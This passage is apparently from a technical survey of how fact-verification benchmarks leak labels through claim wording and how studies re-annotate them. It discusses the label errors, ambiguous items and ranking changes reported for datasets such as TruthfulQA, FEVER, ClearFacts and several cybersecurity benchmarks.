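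This shows that the smaller benchmark can still separate weak models from stronger ones. It doesn't show that the original scores were sound, because the models would rank in the same order if the clues helped them all about equally. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and a more capable model might exploit the clues more.

### Rewriting, pruning or changing the source

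Pruning adds no new text, so existing label checks still apply to the pairs that remain. But it makes the dataset smaller and changes its mix of subjects. The pruned TruthfulQA keeps 19 of 24 history questions but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 3 of 16 about nutrition, probably because the true answer to a superstition question is so often "nothing happens". Where nearly every pair has the same fault, as in HaluEval, pruning would probably leave very little.

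Removing items can also create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every false sentence containing "no" makes the word a sign that a sentence isn't false. Audit-Prune guards against this by recalculating after each removal, but only for the features it measures.

Rewriting claims can preserve their subjects, but every new sentence needs its label checked again. Namjoo and colleagues found this when they made a test set with the usual clues reversed, to see whether TruthfulQA misleads classifiers trained on it. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 for plain true answers and for false answers full of negations and hedges. In the first batch, adding negations often made the false answers true. The revised instructions include an example about whether ostriches bury their heads in sand, where "There is no head-burying behavior" has the right style for a false answer but is true.

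Even under the revised instructions, a checking model flagged 40 of the 111 pairs in the final set because restyling had slightly changed the meaning of the false answer. The researchers kept these pairs after verifying them against written sources. Of the 240 pairs Claude generated, 131 survived all the checks.

Results on the finished set showed that leakage in training data can make a classifier less accurate. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on the full TruthfulQA chose the true answer in 26.7% of the reversed pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When trained on the pruned version instead, it chose correctly in 45.0%. Pruning improved five of the nine classifiers by more than chance would explain. On another 131 pairs, written without regard to style, pruning made no clear difference to any of the nine.

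Schuster and colleagues rewrote both the claims and the evidence for part of FEVER, so that each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted. For the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor, they kept the real evidence and added an invented sentence describing him as American. They also added the claim that he is American, which the invented sentence supports and the real one refutes. The wording of a claim therefore can't predict its label. A leading system scored 81.8% on ordinary FEVER claims but 58.7% on the new pairs.

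Two people relabeled 285 of the resulting pairs and agreed with 94% of the labels. The other 6% could account for only a few points of the system's drop. The labels make sense only under the faithfulness criterion. For example, one pair labels "Tim Roth is an American actor" as supported, although the claim is false. A verifier that relies on its own knowledge over the evidence will therefore lose points.

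VitaminC uses the same idea on a larger scale, with evidence taken partly from successive versions of Wikipedia sentences. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) reports that a claim-only classifier scored 50% on the part based on real revisions, no better than always answering "supported". The AUC of 0.550 in the table is slightly above chance. This may be because Namjoo and colleagues left out the cases with neutral evidence, so some claims appeared only with the label "supported".

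A builder could do this with Tolver by keeping the claim that the library moved two years after the leak and writing a second source text in which the library moved in 1916. The claim is false for the first text and true for the second, so its wording can't reveal the label, even through clues that nobody has thought to look for. Minimal pairs offer less protection, because a single added "not" can still reveal which claim is false. A second source text adds work, because someone has to make sure that the date is consistent throughout and that the new labels are right.

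### Low leakage with wrong labels

If a builder labeled claims by tossing a coin, the wording could not predict the labels. The AUC would be about 0.5, and the dataset would pass a claim-only test with about half of its labels wrong.

Label errors can even hide leakage. If the two labels are equally common and a fraction *e* of them are wrong at random, the formula has the same form as the one for accuracy:

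measured AUC = *e* + real AUC × (1 − 2*e*)

With 10% label error, a real AUC of 0.715 would appear as 0.672, so correcting the labels would make the dataset seem to leak more.

A low AUC also rules out only the clues that the classifier can use. The six features barely separate FEVER's claims, with 54.8% accuracy. But *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a language model trained on the claims alone correctly labeled 79% of those that were either supported or refuted. Some of the difference may come from the language model's knowledge, but particular words and phrases can also reveal a label without changing any of the six features.

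Filtering doesn't necessarily remove such clues. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose how a passage continues. Its builders made it partly to reduce the number of items that a model could guess from the options. Without the questions, Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier still got 93% of GoldenSwag right, compared with 87% of HellaSwag. They did not test the pruned TruthfulQA, which came later, so its AUC of 0.528 applies only to the six features that the pruning algorithm was designed to balance.

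Namjoo and colleagues' classifier would get almost identical input from the two Tolver paragraphs, which began with the same library and differed only in that one had "five" where the other had "two". Swapping their labels would not change that input.

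## Re-annotating published benchmarks

Finding wrong labels in a dataset requires going back to the source text. Researchers have done this for several benchmarks already in use. Rereading every item is expensive, so they usually use language models to select the items that people reread. The selection affects how many errors they find and which models look better after the labels are corrected.

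### From 1,749 items to 344

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took statements and documents from 14 public datasets. A statement is "attributable" if its document supports it, and "not attributable" if the document contradicts it or doesn't mention it. A language model first removed statements that nobody could check as written, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." This step removed about 42% of the statements, and a program removed another 3% that nearly copied their documents. The researchers kept 1,749 items, about half with each label, and looked for label errors in four steps:

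1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged each statement and explained their verdicts. For about 40% of the items, at least one model disagreed with the label.
2. Three judges, all versions of GPT-4o mini with different instructions, read the explanations for these items. One checked that the explanation covered every part of the statement, another that the verdict followed from the reasoning, and the third that each step was justified. Only 344 items had an explanation that satisfied all three.
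3. Two of five researchers read each of these items along with the model's explanation. They answered two questions: is the reasoning correct, and is anything about it debatable?
4. If both accepted the reasoning and found nothing debatable, the item counted as mislabeled. If both rejected it and found nothing debatable, the model was wrong. The rest counted as ambiguous, after a second look to catch the annotators' own mistakes.

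The researchers found 117 mislabeled items (6.7% of the collection) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%). The model was wrong on the other 68.

The annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the items in the first round, which suggests that a single reader would have judged these 344 items poorly. Agreement seems to have required matching answers to both questions, and the first two steps had left mostly difficult items, so the figure doesn't show how often people disagree about claims in general.

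The label counts before and after the review imply that at least 69 of the 117 corrections changed "not attributable" to "attributable". Some of these may reflect a change of rule rather than a mistake. The four models were instructed to accept a statement that the document "strongly implied", and the annotators' instructions also allowed implied information. An earlier annotator who required explicit support could have correctly rejected the same statement under that stricter rule.

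### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items by their main cause. The other 2.5% fit none of these categories.

| Kind | Share | Document | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | Describes a fashion photographer called Richardson | Terry Richardson is a famous photographer |
| Linguistic: the wording has more than one reasonable reading | 29.6% | A betting company deletes a tweet and says it was a joke, with no offense meant | The company apologizes |
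| Knowledge: the verdict needs a fact that the document lacks | 20.1% | Lists a language's consonants in phonetic symbols, including ɲ | The language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on rounding | 10.1% | The average American man weighs 197.9 pounds | He weighs around 198 pounds |

About a fifth of the ambiguous items were therefore ambiguous because they required outside knowledge. The share could be higher, because an item can be ambiguous for several reasons and the researchers counted only the main one. For example, one statement used "Red Devils" where the document had "United". A reader has to know that both are names for Manchester United and also work out that the document means that club.

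The annotators had a low threshold for calling something debatable. Most readers would accept that 197.9 is "around 198". The instructions listed widely known facts, such as Christmas being in December, as possible sources of ambiguity. A team with a higher threshold would have found fewer ambiguous items and probably more mislabeled ones.

The models' verdicts on these items also depended on the rule in the prompt. OpenAI's o1 accepted about 86% of the ambiguous statements when the prompt allowed strong implication, and about 60% when the prompt allowed no missing information and included nine worked examples.

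### The items nobody reread

If the annotators' decisions were right, 6.7% and 9.1% are lower bounds for this collection, because nobody reread the other 1,405 items. On about 1,050 of them, all four models agreed with the label, but they could have made the same mistake as the original annotator. On the other 355 or so, at least one model disagreed with the label, but no explanation passed all three judges. A wrong label would have stayed in place if a model gave the right verdict but explained it badly.

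Seo and colleagues report that preliminary experiments found few problems among the uninspected items. But if even 3% of those labels were wrong, there would be 42 more errors, and the error rate for the whole collection would rise from 6.7% to 9.1%. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image datasets, similar checks by model judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

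The annotators could also have been persuaded to change a label that was right, because they read a model's argument against the label before deciding. Their instructions also encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, though without fully trusting it. The annotators for *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two datasets of sentences translated into formal logic, worked without seeing the outputs of the models under test.

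Seo and colleagues warn that the lower bounds don't apply to the 14 original datasets, because the team first removed many statements and balanced the two labels.

### How MiniCheck fell from second to fifth

The researchers corrected the 117 wrong labels and removed the 159 ambiguous items. They call the cleaned set ClearFacts and the removed items GrayFacts. They then compared nine verifiers on the data before and after cleaning, leaving out the four models that had helped find the errors. The table gives the top five by macro F1, which averages performance over the two labels. The GrayFacts scores use the original labels.

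| Verifier | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, the only one of the nine trained specifically for this task, dropped from second place to fifth. Some of that drop may be due to chance. MiniCheck had led o1 by only 0.7 points before cleaning, and it finished half a point behind R1-Llama, well within the margin of error for about 1,600 items. But o1 finished 4.2 points ahead of MiniCheck, which is too large a gap to be chance.

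Removing the ambiguous items alone would have put o1 about 1.4 points ahead, according to a rough estimate that treats F1 as accuracy. Correcting the labels then widened its lead.

A score of 9.4 on GrayFacts is far below what random guessing would achieve. Seo and colleagues suggest that the original datasets had different conventions for ambiguous cases. A simpler explanation is that an item could enter GrayFacts only if one of four general-purpose models had disagreed with its label. Models that resemble those four will usually disagree with the label too. MiniCheck resembles them less, so it loses fewer points on these items and gains less when they are removed.

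Using models to find wrong labels can favor similar models, even when every correction is right. The wrong labels that remain are mostly those the detecting models did not dispute, and a verifier that makes the same mistakes is wrongly scored as correct on them.

Leaving out the four detecting models removes the most obvious beneficiaries, but some of the remaining models are related to them. These include o1, from the same company as two of the detectors, and R1-Llama, from the same family as a third. MiniCheck isn't fully independent either, since Llama 3.1 405B wrote part of its training data.

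Two verifiers with similar scores can dispute the labels of very different items. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared a 7B version of MiniCheck with GPT-4 Turbo. The two models had almost the same average accuracy, at 77.4% and 76.2%. But on five of 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them called unsupported. If Seo and colleagues' annotators had also reviewed the items where MiniCheck disagreed with the benchmark's labels, they would probably have found other errors, and some of those corrections would have raised MiniCheck's score.

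Correcting labels changes model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the rankings before and after correction had a correlation of 0.90. One model gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for 13% of its original successes, so its score rose by only a point. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), which covers systems that turn questions into database queries, reports only a weak correlation between the two rankings. A builder can't assume either result without relabeling at least a sample.

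### The audit that found 23.8%

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They flagged a question when at least half of the models that gave a readable answer agreed on one that differed from the official answer. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions by searching authoritative sources, such as public databases of software vulnerabilities.

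GPT-5.4 judged 238 of the official answers wrong (23.8%) and 653 right. In another 16 cases, it judged both the official answer and the models' answer wrong, and it reached no verdict on the other 91. Two people reviewed 50 of these decisions and confirmed 46. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models under test, but it can't have simply favored the models' answers, since it judged the official answer right in about two thirds of the cases.

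Berriche and colleagues do not treat 23.8% as the benchmarks' overall error rate, because label errors are more common among disputed items. The 238 wrong answers amount to 0.5% of all the questions, but that isn't the overall error rate either, because nobody checked the undisputed questions.

For each of the 653 correct official answers, at least half of the models that gave a readable answer had chosen the same wrong one. This is evidence that models often share mistakes. Replacing official answers with the models' majority answer would have introduced far more errors than it fixed.

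Some of the errors are clear. One question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The correct answer is 52 bytes, but the benchmark's answer is 60. Other cases are less clear. For one software flaw, the official record contains two severity ratings from different bodies, and the benchmark uses the higher one. GPT-5.4 marked this as an error because the flaw's description mentions only a denial of service. Seo and colleagues' annotators might have called it ambiguous.

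Rankings in these benchmarks also changed when the researchers kept the labels the same but standardized settings such as prompt wording and how a program extracts a model's answer. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Measuring the effect of corrected labels therefore requires keeping all these settings fixed.

### Labels that a verifier can challenge

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that searches the scientific literature, tested it on three existing datasets, and then reviewed the cases where its verdicts differed from the labels.

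| Dataset | Claims | Disagreements | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | 32 looked like annotation noise |
| SciFact | 188 | 29 | In 12, the dataset's evidence didn't support its label. Experts could settle 10 of the other 17, and sided with the verifier in 4 |
| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 | 14 were not checkable claims. Experts reread 30 of the others, and sided with the verifier in 28 |

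The Factcheck-Bench result, 32 out of 36, is less decisive than it looks. The researchers did the review themselves, and the dataset gives no reasons for its labels for them to check. "Annotation noise" also includes claims with no clear answer, such as the claim that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" since the 1980s, which the dataset labels false. On SciFact, where the labels come with evidence, the experts agreed with the dataset in six of the ten cases they could settle.

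The verifier's judgments and the datasets' labels were also sometimes based on different criteria. One SciFact claim is that medications for attention deficit disorder don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract supplied with the claim supports it, but newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The label is therefore right if judged by faithfulness to the abstract, but doubtful if judged by factual correctness. When Seo and colleagues checked 90 SciFact claims against the supplied documents alone, they found only one ambiguous item.

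Huang and colleagues argue that a benchmark's labels should stay open to revision. In their own dataset of claims from AI-written research reports, each label comes with a written justification. They call their procedure Audit-then-Score:

1. A new verifier judges every claim in the current version.
2. Wherever it disagrees with a label, it submits its verdict and its evidence.
3. An auditor, either an expert or another model, compares the new justification with the old one and accepts the change only if the new one is stronger.
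4. The accepted changes produce a new numbered version, and the verifier receives its score on that version.

To test the procedure, the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the claims that specialists were labeling. They made 120 of these by adding an error to a sentence from a real report. For example, one sentence listed a language learner's persistence as one of several factors in listening scores, and the altered version called it the main factor.

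Working alone, the specialists correctly judged 60.8% of the hidden claims, although every report was in their own field. After three rounds of auditing increasingly capable verifiers, they correctly judged 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, they corrected 32 mistakes after seeing a correct verdict and abandoned four correct answers after seeing a wrong one.

The improvement is large, but the specialists saw the same claims again in each round. Huang and colleagues don't report a comparison with specialists who reread the claims without a verifier's argument, so some of the gain may come from the extra attention. Someone who called every hidden claim unsupported would have scored 84%, so the test mostly measures whether specialists notice planted errors and provides little evidence about whether they wrongly reject true claims.

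The whole dataset took more than 400 expert hours. The first round of labeling took about two thirds of that time, and the audits took less time as fewer claims remained in dispute.

Audit-then-Score has the same weakness as the other methods, since a wrong label stays in place until a verifier disputes it. A verifier can also raise its own score by winning a challenge. Huang and colleagues recognize that repeated changes could tune the labels to the reasoning style of the verifiers and auditors. They plan to watch accuracy on the hidden claims and to have experts review the labels again whenever more than 5% of the verdicts change. Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable, so each score has to be published with its version.

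### From model outputs to planted errors

Most of the disputed labels in these studies describe mistakes that models made on their own, not planted errors. Eleven of Seo and colleagues' 14 datasets come from a collection called LLM-AggreFact, which Godbole and Jia also used. Ten of those 11 contain summaries or answers that language systems wrote and people then labeled. The other, Wice, contains claims that people wrote on Wikipedia. Of the remaining three datasets, SciFact takes its claims from sentences that cite scientific papers, and HoVer and CoverBench test complex reasoning. Seo and colleagues don't separate any planted errors in HoVer and CoverBench from natural ones. The cybersecurity benchmarks are mostly exam-style questions with official answers.

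Only Huang and colleagues' dataset clearly has both types, so it allows a comparison. About a month after the labeling, the researchers showed the specialists how they had made the hidden claims, and the specialists confirmed 99.3% of those labels. When the same specialists relabeled the ordinary claims, they repeated their earlier verdict 92.7% of the time. Confirming a label is easier than choosing one again, so the gap doesn't reflect label quality alone. Still, a record of the edit helps, because a reviewer can look at the changed words instead of searching the literature.

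Builders of planted-error datasets can therefore learn very little from the 6.7% error rate. Labels for natural mistakes go wrong when an annotator overlooks evidence or applies the wrong rule, while labels for planted errors go wrong when the edit fails. Either problem can leave a true claim labeled as false.

The kinds of ambiguity carry over better, because they come from how a claim relates to its source, regardless of who wrote it. A model told to plant an error in the Tolver paragraph might change "about a third" of the books to "30%". Whether that makes the claim false depends on how much rounding the reader allows.

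The specialists' 60.8% is also a reason for caution when re-annotating planted errors. Readers who don't know where the edit is can easily miss it and "correct" a false label to true. Before changing an intended label, a re-annotator should check the original wording.

### Deleting ambiguous items or adding a third label

The argument for deleting ambiguous items is that scoring with two labels requires each item to have one right answer. If careful readers can defend either verdict, marking one of them wrong adds noise to the score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, the two best verifiers on ClearFacts, gave the same verdict on 85.3% of its items but on only 69.2% of those in GrayFacts.

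However, Seo and colleagues looked for ambiguous items to delete only where a model had disagreed with the label. Suppose two documents each contain a half-apology like the betting company's, and every model accepts the statement that the company apologized. An item labeled "not attributable" can reach the annotators, who will remove it, while one labeled "attributable" stays and counts as correct for every model. The deleted items are mostly ones that models had been getting wrong, so scores rise even if the remaining set is only slightly clearer. Every verifier they compared gained between 8 and 13 points from the cleaning as a whole. A fairer method would also search for ambiguity in a random sample, regardless of the models' verdicts.

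Deletion also hides how verifiers handle loose paraphrases and half-stated facts, which are very common in summaries and search answers. A developer may need to know whether a verifier accepts nearly all of these claims or rejects nearly all, even if neither behavior is wrong.

A third label would keep these claims in the dataset, but people have trouble applying one consistently, as Bao and colleagues' annotators did with the label "questionable". *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* notes that researchers have no standard criteria for flagging a sentence as ambiguous, and that other choices could be just as defensible.

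Ambiguous items are also awkward to score. If either verdict earns credit, every system gains the same points, and the ranking is the same as if the item had been deleted. If only the answer "ambiguous" earns credit, the benchmark tests whether a system can recognize ambiguity. Measuring this useful skill requires dependable labels for ambiguity, which would probably take a lot of work to produce, since first-round agreement was 52.4%.

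*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, leaves about 95 disputed answers unchanged. In each case, a capable system disagreed with the official answer, but the researchers couldn't prove that answer wrong, so they kept it and documented the dispute. This avoids replacing one doubtful answer with another, but the doubtful answers still count towards the score.

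For a two-label benchmark, the best compromise is probably to leave ambiguous items out of the main score but publish them with a third label and the reason for the doubt. The reason can help a builder repair many of these items, for example by adding the missing fact about ɲ to the document, changing "Terry Richardson" to "Richardson", or stating how much rounding is acceptable. Disputes over wording are harder to fix. No extra fact will settle whether "no offense was meant" is an apology, so the builder would have to write a different claim.
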